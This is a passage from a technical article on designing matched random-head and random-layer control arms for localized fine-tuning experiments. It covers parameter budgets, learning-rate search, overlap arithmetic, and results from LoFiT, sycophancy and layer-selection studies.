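| Value matrices, 32 selected heads | 1.65 million | 74.7 |
| All attention matrices in all layers, rank 2 | 1.92 million | 79.2 |
| All attention matrices in all layers, rank 16 | 15.3 million | 79.0 |

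Training the selected heads instead of random ones gained 3.6 points. Training the selected heads' value matrices instead of their query and key matrices gained 3.5. A mismatch in matrix type between the arms could therefore hide an advantage of this size or create a false one. Pinpoint tuning trains all four matrices of each head in Llama-2-13B, so its random arm should too.

The last two rows show why it helps to match parameter budgets when comparing selected heads with the whole network. The rank-16 arm beat the selected heads, but it had nine times as many parameters, which could have explained its lead. The rank-2 arm did just as well with nearly the same budget as the selected heads, so the lead must have another cause. Zhang suggests that adapters in every layer can also improve the features that the heads compare.

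Training the keys of a random head can also alter a selected head, because four query heads share each key matrix in this model. Zhang's selected heads used 20 of these key-sharing groups, and some of the random sets shared between four and nine of them. To remove the overlap, Zhang repeated the comparison with only the query matrices trainable. The selected heads still led by 3.5 points, and in a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, their lead grew from 2.1 to 4.5. This is good evidence that the lead didn't come from changes to other heads, and a query-only arm is easy to add to any experiment on a model with shared keys.

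### Rank and freezing in adapter experiments

Researchers now often run localized fine-tuning through LoRA to save memory, and this makes the parameter count harder to match. When one adapter serves all the chosen heads in a layer, they share one of its two thin matrices. For the query matrices, the count is

rank × (hidden size × number of layers used + head size × number of heads)

so the same number of heads costs more when they are spread over more layers. Zhang's published counts fit this formula if the 32 selected heads lie in 12 layers. A further set of control heads, which could come from any layer, had up to 1.38 million trainable query parameters, compared with 0.85 million for the selected heads. Zhang attributes the excess to the number of shared key groups, but query-only arms don't train any keys, so the number of layers is the better explanation.

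In Llama-2-13B, the difference in parameter count can be large. If 64 selected heads sat in 15 layers, rank-16 adapters on their query matrices would have 1.4 million parameters. Sixty-four heads drawn at random from the whole model would fall in about 32 layers on average, and their adapters would have 2.8 million. A layer-matched draw, which takes as many random heads from each layer as the selected set has there, avoids this mismatch, as does giving every head its own adapter.

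Equal rank doesn't guarantee equal budgets either. Mytsyk and colleagues describe their comparison of sycophancy treatments as parameter-matched because every method uses LoRA, at rank 8 throughout. But their pinpoint arm adapted only the query and output matrices of 32 heads, while the arm without selection adapted all four kinds of matrix in all 576 heads. Counted the same way, that is at most 1.1 million parameters against 3.8 million. The way a model stores its matrices can also affect the budget. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) split one model's combined query-key-value matrix into three before adding adapters, so that both models had 8,114,176 adapter parameters.

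Changing a LoRA adapter's rank to equalize parameter counts also changes how fast the adapter learns, because LoRA usually multiplies its update by a constant divided by the rank. An arm with a new rank therefore needs a new learning-rate search.

The experimenter also has to make sure that frozen heads stay frozen. Software usually stores all the heads of a layer in one matrix, so freezing the matrix would also freeze the heads meant to be trained. Setting the gradients of the other heads to zero may not be enough, because many optimizers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step even when its gradient is zero. Mytsyk and colleagues set the adapter entries for unselected heads to zero at the start, masked their gradients, reset the entries to zero after every step and automatically checked that they stayed at zero. A random arm should use the same code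 with a different list of heads.

### Training steps and stopping

Selected and random arms should train on the same examples in the same batches for the same number of steps. This is easy to arrange, but comparisons with full fine-tuning often don't match training this way. On Llama-2-13B, Chen and colleagues ran full fine-tuning for 120 steps and pinpoint tuning for 240. At 32 dialogues per step, that is 3,840 dialogues for full fine-tuning and 7,680 for pinpoint tuning.

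They report that they stopped training when the loss converged, so full fine-tuning may have needed fewer steps. But the learning rate fell to zero over each run, and the loss levels off when updates become tiny, even if a longer run would have reached a lower loss. The unequal run lengths also make the side effects hard to interpret, since more steps might have done further damage to the fully fine-tuned model.

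Giving two methods the same training time does not give them the same number of training steps. Pinpoint tuning processed 9.7 examples per second and full fine-tuning 2.8, so in the same number of hours pinpoint tuning would take more than three times as many steps. An equal-time comparison is a legitimate way to measure efficiency, but it does not control for the amount of training.

A fixed number of steps can still disadvantage an arm that learns slowly, as sparse random masks did at low learning rates. Another option is to give every arm the same maximum length and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training. Mytsyk and colleagues tested each supervised arm five times per pass through the data and kept the checkpoint with the least sycophancy on validation questions, which were reserved for such choices. They also required the model to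 give readable answers, both with and without user pressure, on at least 90% of the questions. Without this requirement, they could have selected a broken model. The pinpoint arm's first checkpoint, for example, had a low sycophancy score but gave readable answers to both versions of only 37 out of 100 questions.

### Equal search effort

Even with identical parameter counts and steps, one arm can win because the researchers spent more time finding good settings for it. Suppose two arms are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, partly because of the settings and partly by chance. If one arm gets five runs and the other gets one, the best of the five will on average score 2.3 points above the mean, making the first arm seem 2.3 points better.

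Alderete and colleagues trained two small models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three points. When they chose both learning rates by the same search on one of the models, the gap closed. They also cite earlier studies in which equal tuning reversed a reported gain, or in which the ranking of two models depended on how many settings the researchers tried for each.

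Most of the hyperparameter search should go to the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), which covers more than 3,000 experiments, found the methods much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several supposed improvements on LoRA reach similar peak scores once each method is tuned separately. The best learning rates differed between methods, so a shared rate would have favored some of them.

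Few papers meet this standard. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduced fine-tuning methods. Nearly all compared methods on the same starting model and data, but only 25 clearly established all the relevant conditions, including which modules were trained and how many parameters those modules had. Only seven documented using separate validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three options. Most of the others reported too little to show whether their comparisons were fair.

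For a random-head control, each arm needs its own sweep over the same range of learning rates, with the same number of trials. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow. Zhang tried only three rates per arm, and for the additional control heads the highest rate worked best in three of four sweeps. Those heads might have done better with an even higher rate. Random heads may well need higher rates than selected ones, as sparse masks needed higher rates than dense ones.

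Some researchers deliberately use the same training configuration for all arms. In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the half of the heads with the largest gradients, the half with the smallest, and a random half of each layer. They argue that a gap under one shared configuration already shows a difference in training efficiency. That is reasonable, but it is a narrower claim than saying the other heads can't learn the task as well, so they also tried other learning rates for the low-ranked heads.

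Experimenters can tune the learning rate for the random arm, but they must not choose its heads based on results. Training ten random sets and reporting only the best is another selection method. A practical solution is to tune the learning rate on a few random draws, fix it, and then report every result from a fresh series of draws. The selected arm should get fresh runs too. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) points out that the best learning rate looks better than it is when its score comes from the same training seeds used to choose it.

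### The number of heads

Researchers also tune the number of heads, K. Chen and colleagues tried five values for the selected heads of Llama-2-13B. Truthfulness was 37.5% with 8 heads, 69.0% with 16, 76.8% with 32, 83.0% with 48 and 86.7% with 64. They ran random heads only at 64, the best value for the selected heads. Truthfulness with the selected heads was still rising at 64, and random heads might have kept improving with 96 or 128.

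Giving the random arm the same sweep lets us compare the arms at equal K and at each arm's best K. The comparison at equal K measures how much selection adds for a given budget. It should cover several values of K, because the advantage of selection can disappear as the budget grows, as it did on one task in the MechSparse experiments. The comparison at each arm's best K tests whether selection is needed to reach a given result at all. If 128 random heads matched 64 selected ones, selection would save parameters but wouldn't be necessary.

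Taking K, the number of heads, from another paper is unreliable because the right number may be quite different for another model. *A Few Bad Neurons* used 48 heads in both of its models because the benefit had started to level off near 32 in earlier work, but that earlier result came from one model with 1,600 heads.

It is also unclear which learning rate Chen and colleagues used for the random heads in their 2024 paper. The appendix lists settings for full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning, chosen by what they call a standard hyperparameter sweep, but none for random heads. They probably used the same settings as for the selected heads, but those are uncertain too, since the main text gives a peak learning rate of 0.000005 for pinpoint tuning on Llama-2-13B and the appendix gives 0.00001. If they did not tune the settings for random heads separately, the published margin over random heads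 may overstate the value of choosing the right heads.

### A checklist for matched arms

Selecting the heads also takes compute. Mytsyk and colleagues scored 576 heads on 128 prompts, which takes about 74,000 runs of the model if each head is patched separately. They then trained on 1,600 examples for two passes. A random arm doesn't need to use the selection compute to be a fair control, but readers need the figure to judge whether a small margin over random justifies the selection.

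| | Must match between selected and random arms | Should be reported |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | trainable count, including adapters | exact count for every arm, and any remaining difference |
| Structure | component type, matrices trained, adapter rank | layers used, and any keys or values shared with other heads |
| Freezing | the code that keeps other components fixed | a check that they did not change |
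| Training | data, batch size, maximum steps, learning-rate schedule | steps actually used and examples seen |
| Checkpoints | validation questions and selection rule | the chosen checkpoint in each arm |
| Learning rate | range and number of trials | the best rate, and whether it lay at the edge of the range |
| Number of heads | the values of K tried | results for both arms at every K |
| Selection | nothing, since only the selected arm needs it | its compute cost, and every ranking method tried |

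## Choosing random heads for the comparison

Matching the budget does not determine which heads the random arm should train. Experimenters can draw them in several ways, each of which tests the selection against a different alternative. In the table, K is the number of selected heads and N is the number of heads in the model.

| Draw | Which heads it takes | What the selected arm rules out by beating it |
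|---|---|---|
| Uniform | any K of the N heads, all equally likely | any K heads would train as well |
| Uniform, selected heads excluded | any K of the other N − K heads | the same, with no selected heads in the control |
| Layer-matched | random heads, as many from each layer as the selected set has there | any heads in those layers would train as well |
| Lowest-ranked | the K heads with the lowest scores | the ranking is useless |
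| Selected for a different behavior | the top K heads when the same method ranks them for something else | heads that rank high for anything would train as well |

The last two sets can be useful extra arms, but they aren't random, and only random draws show how well an ordinary set of heads trains. Beating the lowest-ranked heads is especially weak evidence, because the selected heads could do that and still be no better than average.

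### Why the layers matter

Drawing heads uniformly at random spreads them over the whole model. In Llama-2-13B, 64 random heads come to 1.6 per layer on average. Selected heads are often concentrated in certain layers, so training them could beat training randomly drawn heads either because they are the right heads or because they are in the right layers, where any other heads would have done just as well.

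This is a real possibility for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of each head in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to tell sycophantic replies from steadfast ones. Only a few heads gave accurate probes, mostly in the middle layers.

The researchers then steered the models by adding a fixed vector to a component's output while the model ran. In Llama, steering the best heads away from sycophancy reduced the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, while steering the MLP blocks or the residual stream only reduced it to about 44%. In Gemma, steering heads reduced the share from 40.7% to 34.4%, and steering the other two components didn't reduce it.

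Their control was a random vector, not a random set of heads. It did much worse (42.7% in Llama and 45.1% in Gemma), so the direction matters. But the experiment didn't test whether other heads in the same middle layers would have worked too. Steering also involves no training, and the relevant layers may differ between models and ranking methods. The two heads that Chen and colleagues singled out in Llama-2-13B are in layers 16 and 31 of 40, and the second is well past the middle.

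A layer-matched draw takes the same number of random heads from each layer as the selected set contains, so the two sets don't differ in depth. In a small example from *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), layer 10 contains two of the selected heads, and layers 15 and 19 contain one each. The control then draws two random heads from layer 10 and one each from layers 15 and 19.

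Using both kinds of draw splits the margin over uniform heads into two parts:

selected − uniform = (selected − layer-matched) + (layer-matched − uniform)

The difference between the selected and layer-matched arms is the benefit of choosing particular heads within the layers, and the difference between the layer-matched and uniform arms is the benefit of choosing the layers. Suppose the selected arm keeps 85% of its correct answers, the layer-matched arm 82% and the uniform arm 75%. Of the ten-point gap between the selected and uniform arms, three points then come from the heads and seven from the layers.

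Some researchers match random heads on more than their layer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) matched each selected head with another from the same layer that had similar measurable properties. In a 160-million-parameter model, the selected heads had an effect of 1.092, and none of the 200 matched sets had an effect above 0.056.

For sycophancy, the natural property to match is attention to the user's challenge. This would test whether path patching works better than picking the heads that attend most to the challenge. But if the selected heads produce sycophancy by attending to the challenge, the matched heads may produce it too, and the two arms could give similar results even though the selection worked. Matched heads are therefore better as an additional control than as the main one.

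### Overlap with the selected heads

A uniform draw will usually include a few of the selected heads. Each selected head has a K/N chance of being in the draw, so

expected number of shared heads = K × K/N = K²/N

For 64 heads out of 1,600, this is about 2.6. Most draws share between zero and six heads with the selected set.

Overlap makes the random arm more like the selected arm, which shrinks the margin. As a rough model, suppose that training a selected head improves the score by *a*, training any other head improves it by *b*, and the improvements add up. The selected arm then gains K*a*. A share K/N of the random arm's heads also gain *a*, and the rest gain *b*, so

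margin = (1 − K/N) × K(*a* − *b*)

where K(*a* − *b*) is the margin without any overlap. With 64 of 1,600 heads, overlap shrinks the margin by only 4%. With half of all heads, a random set contains half of the selected ones, and the margin is only half as large.

Layer matching increases the overlap between the random and selected heads because it draws from fewer heads. If *k* of a layer's *H* heads are selected, a random draw of *k* heads from that layer includes *k*²/*H* of the selected heads on average. If the 64 selected heads were spread evenly over 15 layers of Llama-2-13B, a layer-matched draw would include about 6.8 of them. If they were spread evenly over only five layers, it would include about 20. Layer-matched draws should therefore exclude the selected heads.

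When more than half of a layer's heads are selected, too few unselected heads remain to provide an equal number of controls. This happened in some late layers when *Thought Anchors* (2025) disabled 512 heads, roughly a quarter of the model's heads. For those layers, the control used the lowest-scoring heads, even though some of them were also selected heads. If 60% of a layer is selected, for example, a third of its control heads have to be selected ones.

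If the selected set contains half of the model's heads, excluding it leaves only one possible control of the same size. That control is the lowest-ranked half, not a random sample. Random-head controls work best when the selected heads are a small share of the model.

### LoFiT: selected and random heads on three tasks

*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) compared selected heads with heads drawn uniformly at random in three models. The method keeps the model's original weights frozen and has two stages. The first stage trains factors that scale every head's output, with a penalty that keeps most of the factors small. After training on the task, the researchers rank the heads by the size of these factors. The second stage discards the factors and trains an offset for each of the top heads, a vector that the model adds to the head's output at every token.

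They selected about 3% of the heads, or 16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama-2-7B and 48 in Llama-2-13B. The offsets for Llama-2-13B contain only 6,144 numbers, while pinpoint tuning trains 168 million parameters in a model of the same size.

The three tasks were TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MQuAKE (questions about what would follow if some fact were different), and CLUTRR (questions about how two characters in a short story are related). None had more than 500 training examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

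| Task | Untrained (%) | Random heads (%) | Selected heads (%) | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 78% |
| MQuAKE | 22.5 | 68.1 | 73.0 | 90% |
| CLUTRR | 63.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 98% |
| Average | 38.5 | 69.4 | 73.4 | 89% |

Gain recovered is the random arm's improvement as a share of the selected arm's. On average, that is (69.4 − 38.5) / (73.4 − 38.5), or 89%. Overlap between the random and selected heads can't explain much of this, since 32 random heads in Llama-2-7B share on average only one head with the selected set. Training offsets on almost any 3% of the heads gave most of the benefit.

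The selection helped most on TruthfulQA, the task closest to sycophancy, where the selected heads beat random ones by 11.5 points in Llama-2-7B, 5.3 in Gemma-7B and 2.4 in Llama-2-13B. On CLUTRR, the random heads in Llama-2-13B beat the selected ones by a point. Yin and colleagues give one score per model and task for the random heads, with no spread, so some of this variation may be luck. Their settings tables list tuned learning rates for LoFiT but none for the random heads, and the margin could be inflated if the random heads' rates were not tuned.

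The ranking method matters too. Yin and colleagues also trained offsets on all the heads at once and selected the heads whose offsets grew largest. Those heads averaged 69.9%, practically the same as random ones. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-13B, they scored 40.1%, far below the 54.3% for random heads. Selecting heads by the accuracy of truthfulness probes did better, with an average of 71.9%.

In a footnote, Yin and colleagues mention two other random draws, one with the same number of heads from every layer and one that favored the more important layers. Both did worse than uniform draws, though the footnote gives no scores. Only the second comes close to a layer-matched draw. If heads from the important layers really trained no better than heads drawn uniformly, LoFiT's margin probably doesn't come from the depth of its heads. The published random arm used uniform draws, the best of the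 three schemes, which makes it a slightly tougher control.

### Heads selected for a different behavior

To test whether the ranking just finds heads that are easy to train for any purpose, Yin and colleagues also trained offsets for one task on heads selected for another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, a task's own heads did significantly better in all three models. With another task's heads, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by as much as 10 points, and in Llama-2-13B it was lower than with random heads. On CLUTRR, the choice of heads made little difference.

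These results are good evidence that the LoFiT heads for two of the tasks are task-specific. They also show that heads selected for the wrong task can train worse than ordinary heads. Beating them may therefore be easier than beating randomly chosen heads, so a comparison with them can't replace the random one.

The comparison is informative only if the method selects different heads for the two behaviors. LoFiT's sets for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. But Shi and colleagues ranked heads by the size of their gradients and got nearly the same ranking for math, coding and following instructions, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. Under that method, the top heads for another task would be almost the same.

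For sycophancy, truthfulness is the obvious second behavior. According to *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, about a third of the top 32 sycophancy heads were also among the top 32 for truthfulness. Two random sets of 32 from Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads would share about four. Still, the two behaviors seem partly separate, because steering Gemma toward truthfulness made its answers more accurate but didn't change how often it abandoned correct ones.

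Truthfulness heads are therefore a more demanding comparison than heads for an unrelated skill such as translation. In either case, readers need to know how many heads the control shares with the sycophancy heads. An experimenter can also replace the shared heads in the control with the next ones in its ranking.

### Top, bottom and random halves in reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues used much larger sets, each containing half of the heads. They took these from the top or bottom of their gradient ranking or drew them at random. The table gives accuracy for two small Qwen3 models on test questions of the same kind as the training questions.

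| Model and task | Untrained (%) | Top half (%) | Bottom half (%) | Random half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, math | 26.6 | 36.7 | 30.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 41.7 | 57.3 | 47.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 53.7 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 42.4 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 50.5 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 |

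The top half beat the bottom half in every case and the random half in five of six. The exception was math with the smaller model, where the random half scored 38.6 and the top half 36.7. Shi and colleagues also tested each model on a second, less similar set of questions. On those, the random half beat the top half with the smaller model in math (79.2 to 76.7) and coding (35.6 to 35.2).

The overlap formula predicts that a random half will score halfway between the top and bottom halves. Four of the six rows fit this to within 0.6 points. Averaged over the table, the top half led the bottom half by 5.8 points and the random half by 2.7. Reporting only the comparison with the bottom half would therefore make the ranking's advantage over random selection look about twice as large as it is.

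The random scores are less certain than the others because each comes from one run on one draw, while the top and bottom scores are averages of three runs. The top half's scores had standard deviations of up to 3.8 points between runs, so we can conclude little from a random half winning by two points or losing by one. On the second coding test, the random half of Qwen3-4B scored 37.9, 15 points behind the top half and below the untrained model's 46.3. With only one run, we can't tell whether random halves tend to score this low or whether this one was an outlier.

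The comparison also mixes the choice of heads with the choice of layers. The random arm trained half of the heads in every layer, but the top half could come from any layer. Shi and colleagues ran a layer-matched version on the instruction task, training the top or bottom half of the heads in each layer.

| Instruction task, accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of the model | 57.3 | 60.7 |
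| Top half of each layer | 52.6 | 57.8 |
| Random half of each layer | 51.6 | 56.3 |
| Bottom half of each layer | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Bottom half of the model | 47.0 | 52.5 |

Matching the layers cuts the margin over random heads from 5.7 points to 1.0 in the smaller model and from 4.4 to 1.5 in the larger one. Most of the apparent benefit of choosing heads on this task seems to have come from choosing layers. I wouldn't generalize from this, because the layer-matched scores have no published spread and Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern. Its top half of heads beat the bottom half by 16.4 points when chosen across the model and by 23.1 when chosen within each layer.

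Shi and colleagues also tested learning rates of 0.000003, 0.000005 and 0.000007 for the bottom half on math and instructions, keeping the top half at 0.000003. The higher rates helped in some cases, but the gap between the halves generally remained. This makes the learning rate a less likely explanation for the bottom half's lower scores, although the highest rate was little more than twice the standard one. They didn't include the random half in this test.

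### Random heads in a safety edit

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), a study of harmful output, reports a much clearer disadvantage for random heads, but it didn't train them. The study sought to make models safer in twelve languages. It first ranked heads by how much they helped with ordinary tasks in a given language, such as naming capitals or classifying news, so the ranking finds heads that matter for working in that language rather than heads that produce harmful answers.

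Next, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers. They call the difference between the copy's weights and the original's the harm vector. They kept only the part of this vector for the output matrices of the chosen heads, scaled it and subtracted it from the original model. A version that used one set of heads for all languages lowered the rate of harmful answers to English prompts from 43% to 26% in Llama 3.1 8B.

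Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, found that editing random heads instead of the chosen ones reduced harmful output only marginally. This supports the choice of heads for that edit, but it is weak evidence about training, because training can teach a head something new, while the edit can only subtract what the harmful fine-tuning put there.

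The size of the edit makes the result harder to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues edited half of all heads, or 512 of 1,024 in an 8-billion-parameter model. A random half would include about 256 of the chosen heads, so editing it should achieve a good part of the reduction if the effects of editing heads simply added up. Either the random set had less overlap than that, or the effects don't add up. Their other results make the second explanation plausible, because harmful output was still high when they edited 25% of the heads and dropped noticeably at 50%.

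Even without training, the outcome of a random-head control can depend on what researchers do to the heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tested twelve sets of 100 heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, all made up of heads that attend strongly to the relevant part of an image. When the researchers blocked the heads from attending to the image, two of the sets affected the model's answers far more than any of 250 layer-matched random sets. When they steered the heads toward one part of the image, none of the twelve sets clearly beat its random controls. So blocking or steering random heads can't replace training them as a control.

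### Recommended draws for a sycophancy experiment

For a set like the 64 heads of pinpoint tuning, I would use these draws, in order of priority:

| Draw | How many sets | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-matched, selected heads excluded | several | the main control for the choice of heads |
| Uniform, selected heads excluded | several | to measure how much the choice of layers contributes |
| Top heads for a different behavior | one | to test whether the heads are specific to sycophancy |
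| Lowest-ranked heads | one, optional | to check that the ranking carries any information |

The uniform draws also make the results easier to compare with LoFiT and with the published run on 64 random heads. Each type of random draw needs several sets because one set can behave very differently from another. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), for example, five layer-matched sets of 29 heads had steering accuracies from 0.008 to 0.650.

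A layer-matched draw picks as many random heads from each layer as were selected there, excluding the selected heads themselves. If a layer doesn't have enough heads left, experimenters should reduce K for both arms or report the overlap. In models where heads share keys and values, they should either leave the shared matrices frozen or also exclude every head that shares them with a selected one.

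Drawing all the sets and saving the lists before training starts prevents anyone from replacing a set because it did well or badly. The write-up should give each set's layers, its overlap with the selected heads and its average path-patching score. If the random sets with higher scores also train better, that is further evidence that the ranking identifies useful heads.

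## Choosing random layers for the comparison

Some methods choose a few whole layers instead of heads, then unfreeze those layers or add LoRA adapters to them, and keep the rest of the model frozen. For these methods, the random arm should train the same number of randomly chosen layers. Random heads would be the wrong control here, just as random layers would be for pinpoint tuning.

*A Few Bad Neurons* uses probes to pick layers and then neurons within them, and trains only the weights attached to those neurons. Training random neurons in the chosen layers would test the choice of neurons, and using the same rule to pick neurons in random layers would test the choice of layers.

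### When equal layer counts mean equal budgets

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, count the adapter parameters in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With adapters on the query, key and value matrices, a layer has

rank × [(1,536 + 1,536) + 2 × (1,536 + 256)] = 6,656 × rank

parameters. At rank 16, any eight layers have 851,968, wherever they are in the model.

Two sets with the same number of layers can have different numbers of trainable parameters if the layers differ in shape or the adapters differ in rank. For example, some mixture-of-experts models start with a few dense layers, and some LoRA variants give certain layers a higher rank. In these cases, the experimenter has to match the parameter count directly.

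Raising the rank can also make up for the parameters lost by training fewer layers. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) trained six of the twelve layers of RoBERTa-base, then doubled the rank, which restored the parameter count of all-layer LoRA. The average GLUE score rose only from 84.70 to 84.79, so a shortage of parameters probably didn't limit the six-layer version.

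### Ways to draw the layers

The number of possible control sets depends heavily on how the experimenter draws them. These are the options for eight layers of a 36-layer model:

| Draw | Possible sets | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Any eight layers | 30,260,340 | the selected layers are scattered |
| Any eight of the 28 unselected layers | 3,108,105 | the same, but without overlap |
| A block of eight neighboring layers | 29 | the selected layers form a block |
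| The first eight or the last eight | 2 | to test a simple rule about depth |

Drawing layers uniformly at random almost always scatters them. If the selected layers form a block, a scattered control differs from them in arrangement as well as position. A randomly placed block avoids the difference in arrangement, but one such block isn't enough because its position can affect the results. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared three blocks of 16 layers in a 48-layer Qwen2.5 model. Training layers 17 to 32 gave a clearly better balance of safety and reasoning than training layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40.

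When a method selects just one layer, the experimenter can train every layer in turn and get the whole distribution of results instead of a sample. If the selected layer ranks third out of 40, a random pick would do at least as well three times in 40. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) did this for a robot-control model made of two 18-layer networks, on five simulated tasks with three seeds each, or 540 runs. In the network that produces the robot's movements, layers 13 to 16 reached about the same success rate, so layer 14, which the researchers chose, wasn't unique. A control using a single random layer might have missed this, depending on which layer was drawn. The approach doesn't extend far beyond single layers, since a 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs.

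Larger sets of layers need several random draws, but published practice varies. *FLoE* (2025) fixed the random seed of its random-layer baseline at 42, so the baseline reflects one sequence of choices. *HELLoRA* (2026) averaged its random baseline over five seeds, but it selected experts (the alternative MLP blocks within a mixture-of-experts layer) rather than layers. Its selected experts beat random ones by 2.4 points on GSM8K, and the random ones slightly beat LoRA without selection.

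### Why the first or last layers are not a random control

Random heads can be drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, which holds depth fixed. Whole layers can't be matched this way, because choosing a layer means choosing a depth. The first *k* and last *k* layers are each a single fixed set chosen by a simple depth rule. If the selected layers beat the last *k*, they are better placed than the end of the model, but an arbitrary set of layers might be too.

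The depth of the trained layer can by itself have a large effect on results. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained single layers of Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a reference model's. Training the first layer gave a win rate of 14.94%, while training the last layer gave 4.03%. A method that picked the first layer by chance would therefore have beaten a last-layer control by almost 11 points.

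Ogawa and colleagues compared their selected half of RoBERTa-base with five fixed halves. The selected layers, those that changed the model's internal representations most, led on GLUE by these margins:

| Fixed set | Selected layers' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| First six layers | 2.5 |
| Both ends | 1.5 |
| Last six layers | 1.3 |
| Every other layer | 0.4 |
| Middle six layers | 0.2 |

The selection appears to add one to two and a half points when compared with the first or last layers alone, but only 0.4 points when compared with alternating layers, the set most like an evenly spread random draw. Ogawa and colleagues ran no random arm, so the table can't show how much results vary between random halves.

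A useful compromise is to replace each selected layer with a random unselected layer two or three positions away, which keeps the depth roughly the same. If the neighbors train equally well, the method has found a good region of the model but not particular layers.

### Small margins on the trained skill

Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, found that random layers performed about as well as selected ones. Qwen2.5-3B wrote solutions to scheduling problems, a program checked them, and LoRA training reinforced the correct ones. Henry put adapters of the same rank in either the eight layers (of 36) most active on these problems or eight random layers. Over three seeds, the random layers reached 40.7% ± 2.6 and the selected ones 39.8% ± 3.5.

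The test was too small to detect a modest advantage. It had six difficulty levels with three to five problems each, so one problem moved a run's score by three to six points. It did show an eight-point loss when the model trained without written reasoning. But with this much variation between runs, a real five-point advantage for the selected layers could have gone unnoticed. Henry also doesn't say whether each seed used a new random set of layers.

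The selected layers, 28 to 35, are the last eight in the model. Activations often grow with depth in transformers, so ranking layers by activity may favor later layers regardless of their role in sycophancy. The experiment is therefore as much a test of the last eight layers as of activity-based selection, and a different ranking method might have worked better.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, tested a different ranking on four models. They used the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output to measure how much the layer turns the residual stream vector, and put adapters in every layer with a similarity below 0.85. The random arm used the same number of randomly chosen layers. They trained the models on math problems, then tested them on math and, to check whether they retained other abilities, on commonsense reasoning.

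| Accuracy (%) | Math, random layers | Math, selected layers | Commonsense, untrained | Commonsense, all layers | Commonsense, random layers | Commonsense, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3 | 66.9 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.3 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.7 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

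On math, the selected layers scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than random layers, which recovered 87 to 97% of the gain. With a gap that small, many random sets might match the selected layers, but Pang and colleagues don't report the spread across random sets or how many they drew.

### Larger margins on retained abilities

On the commonsense tests, training the selected layers gave scores 1.4 to 7.7 points higher than training random layers. The reason for the better retention seems to differ between models. Llama-3.2-3B lost 15.3 points with all layers trained, 2.4 with random layers and 1.0 with the selected layers, so training fewer layers prevented most of the damage whichever layers they were. Mistral-7B lost 27.4, 25.9 and 18.2 points respectively, so training fewer layers hardly helped unless they were the selected ones.

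These scores may partly measure whether the model answers in the expected format. The untrained Llama-3-8B got 32.0%, not far above guessing on questions with three or four options, and it got 61.7% after all-layer training on code. Code seems unlikely to teach that much common sense, though Pang and colleagues call such gains positive transfer. A model that had only learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format would show the same gain.

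Even so, the same runs gave a near-tie on the trained skill and a sizable gap on retained abilities, as in the Model-Dowser comparison.

### How the margin changes with the number of layers

Zuo and colleagues varied the number of trained layers in a 36-layer model. They ranked the layers using a knockout method inspired by path patching, but simpler. For each layer, they set the attention output to zero, then the MLP output, and recorded how much each change affected the probability of the model's preferred next token. They then trained adapters on 3,000 Chinese instruction examples and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

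| Layers trained | Selected | Random | First *k* | Last *k* | Selected below random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 24.62 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 17.11 | 19.48 | 17.32 | 19.79 | 12.2 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 16.42 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 25.0 |
| 16 | 10.31 | 11.85 | 11.71 | 12.03 | 13.0 |
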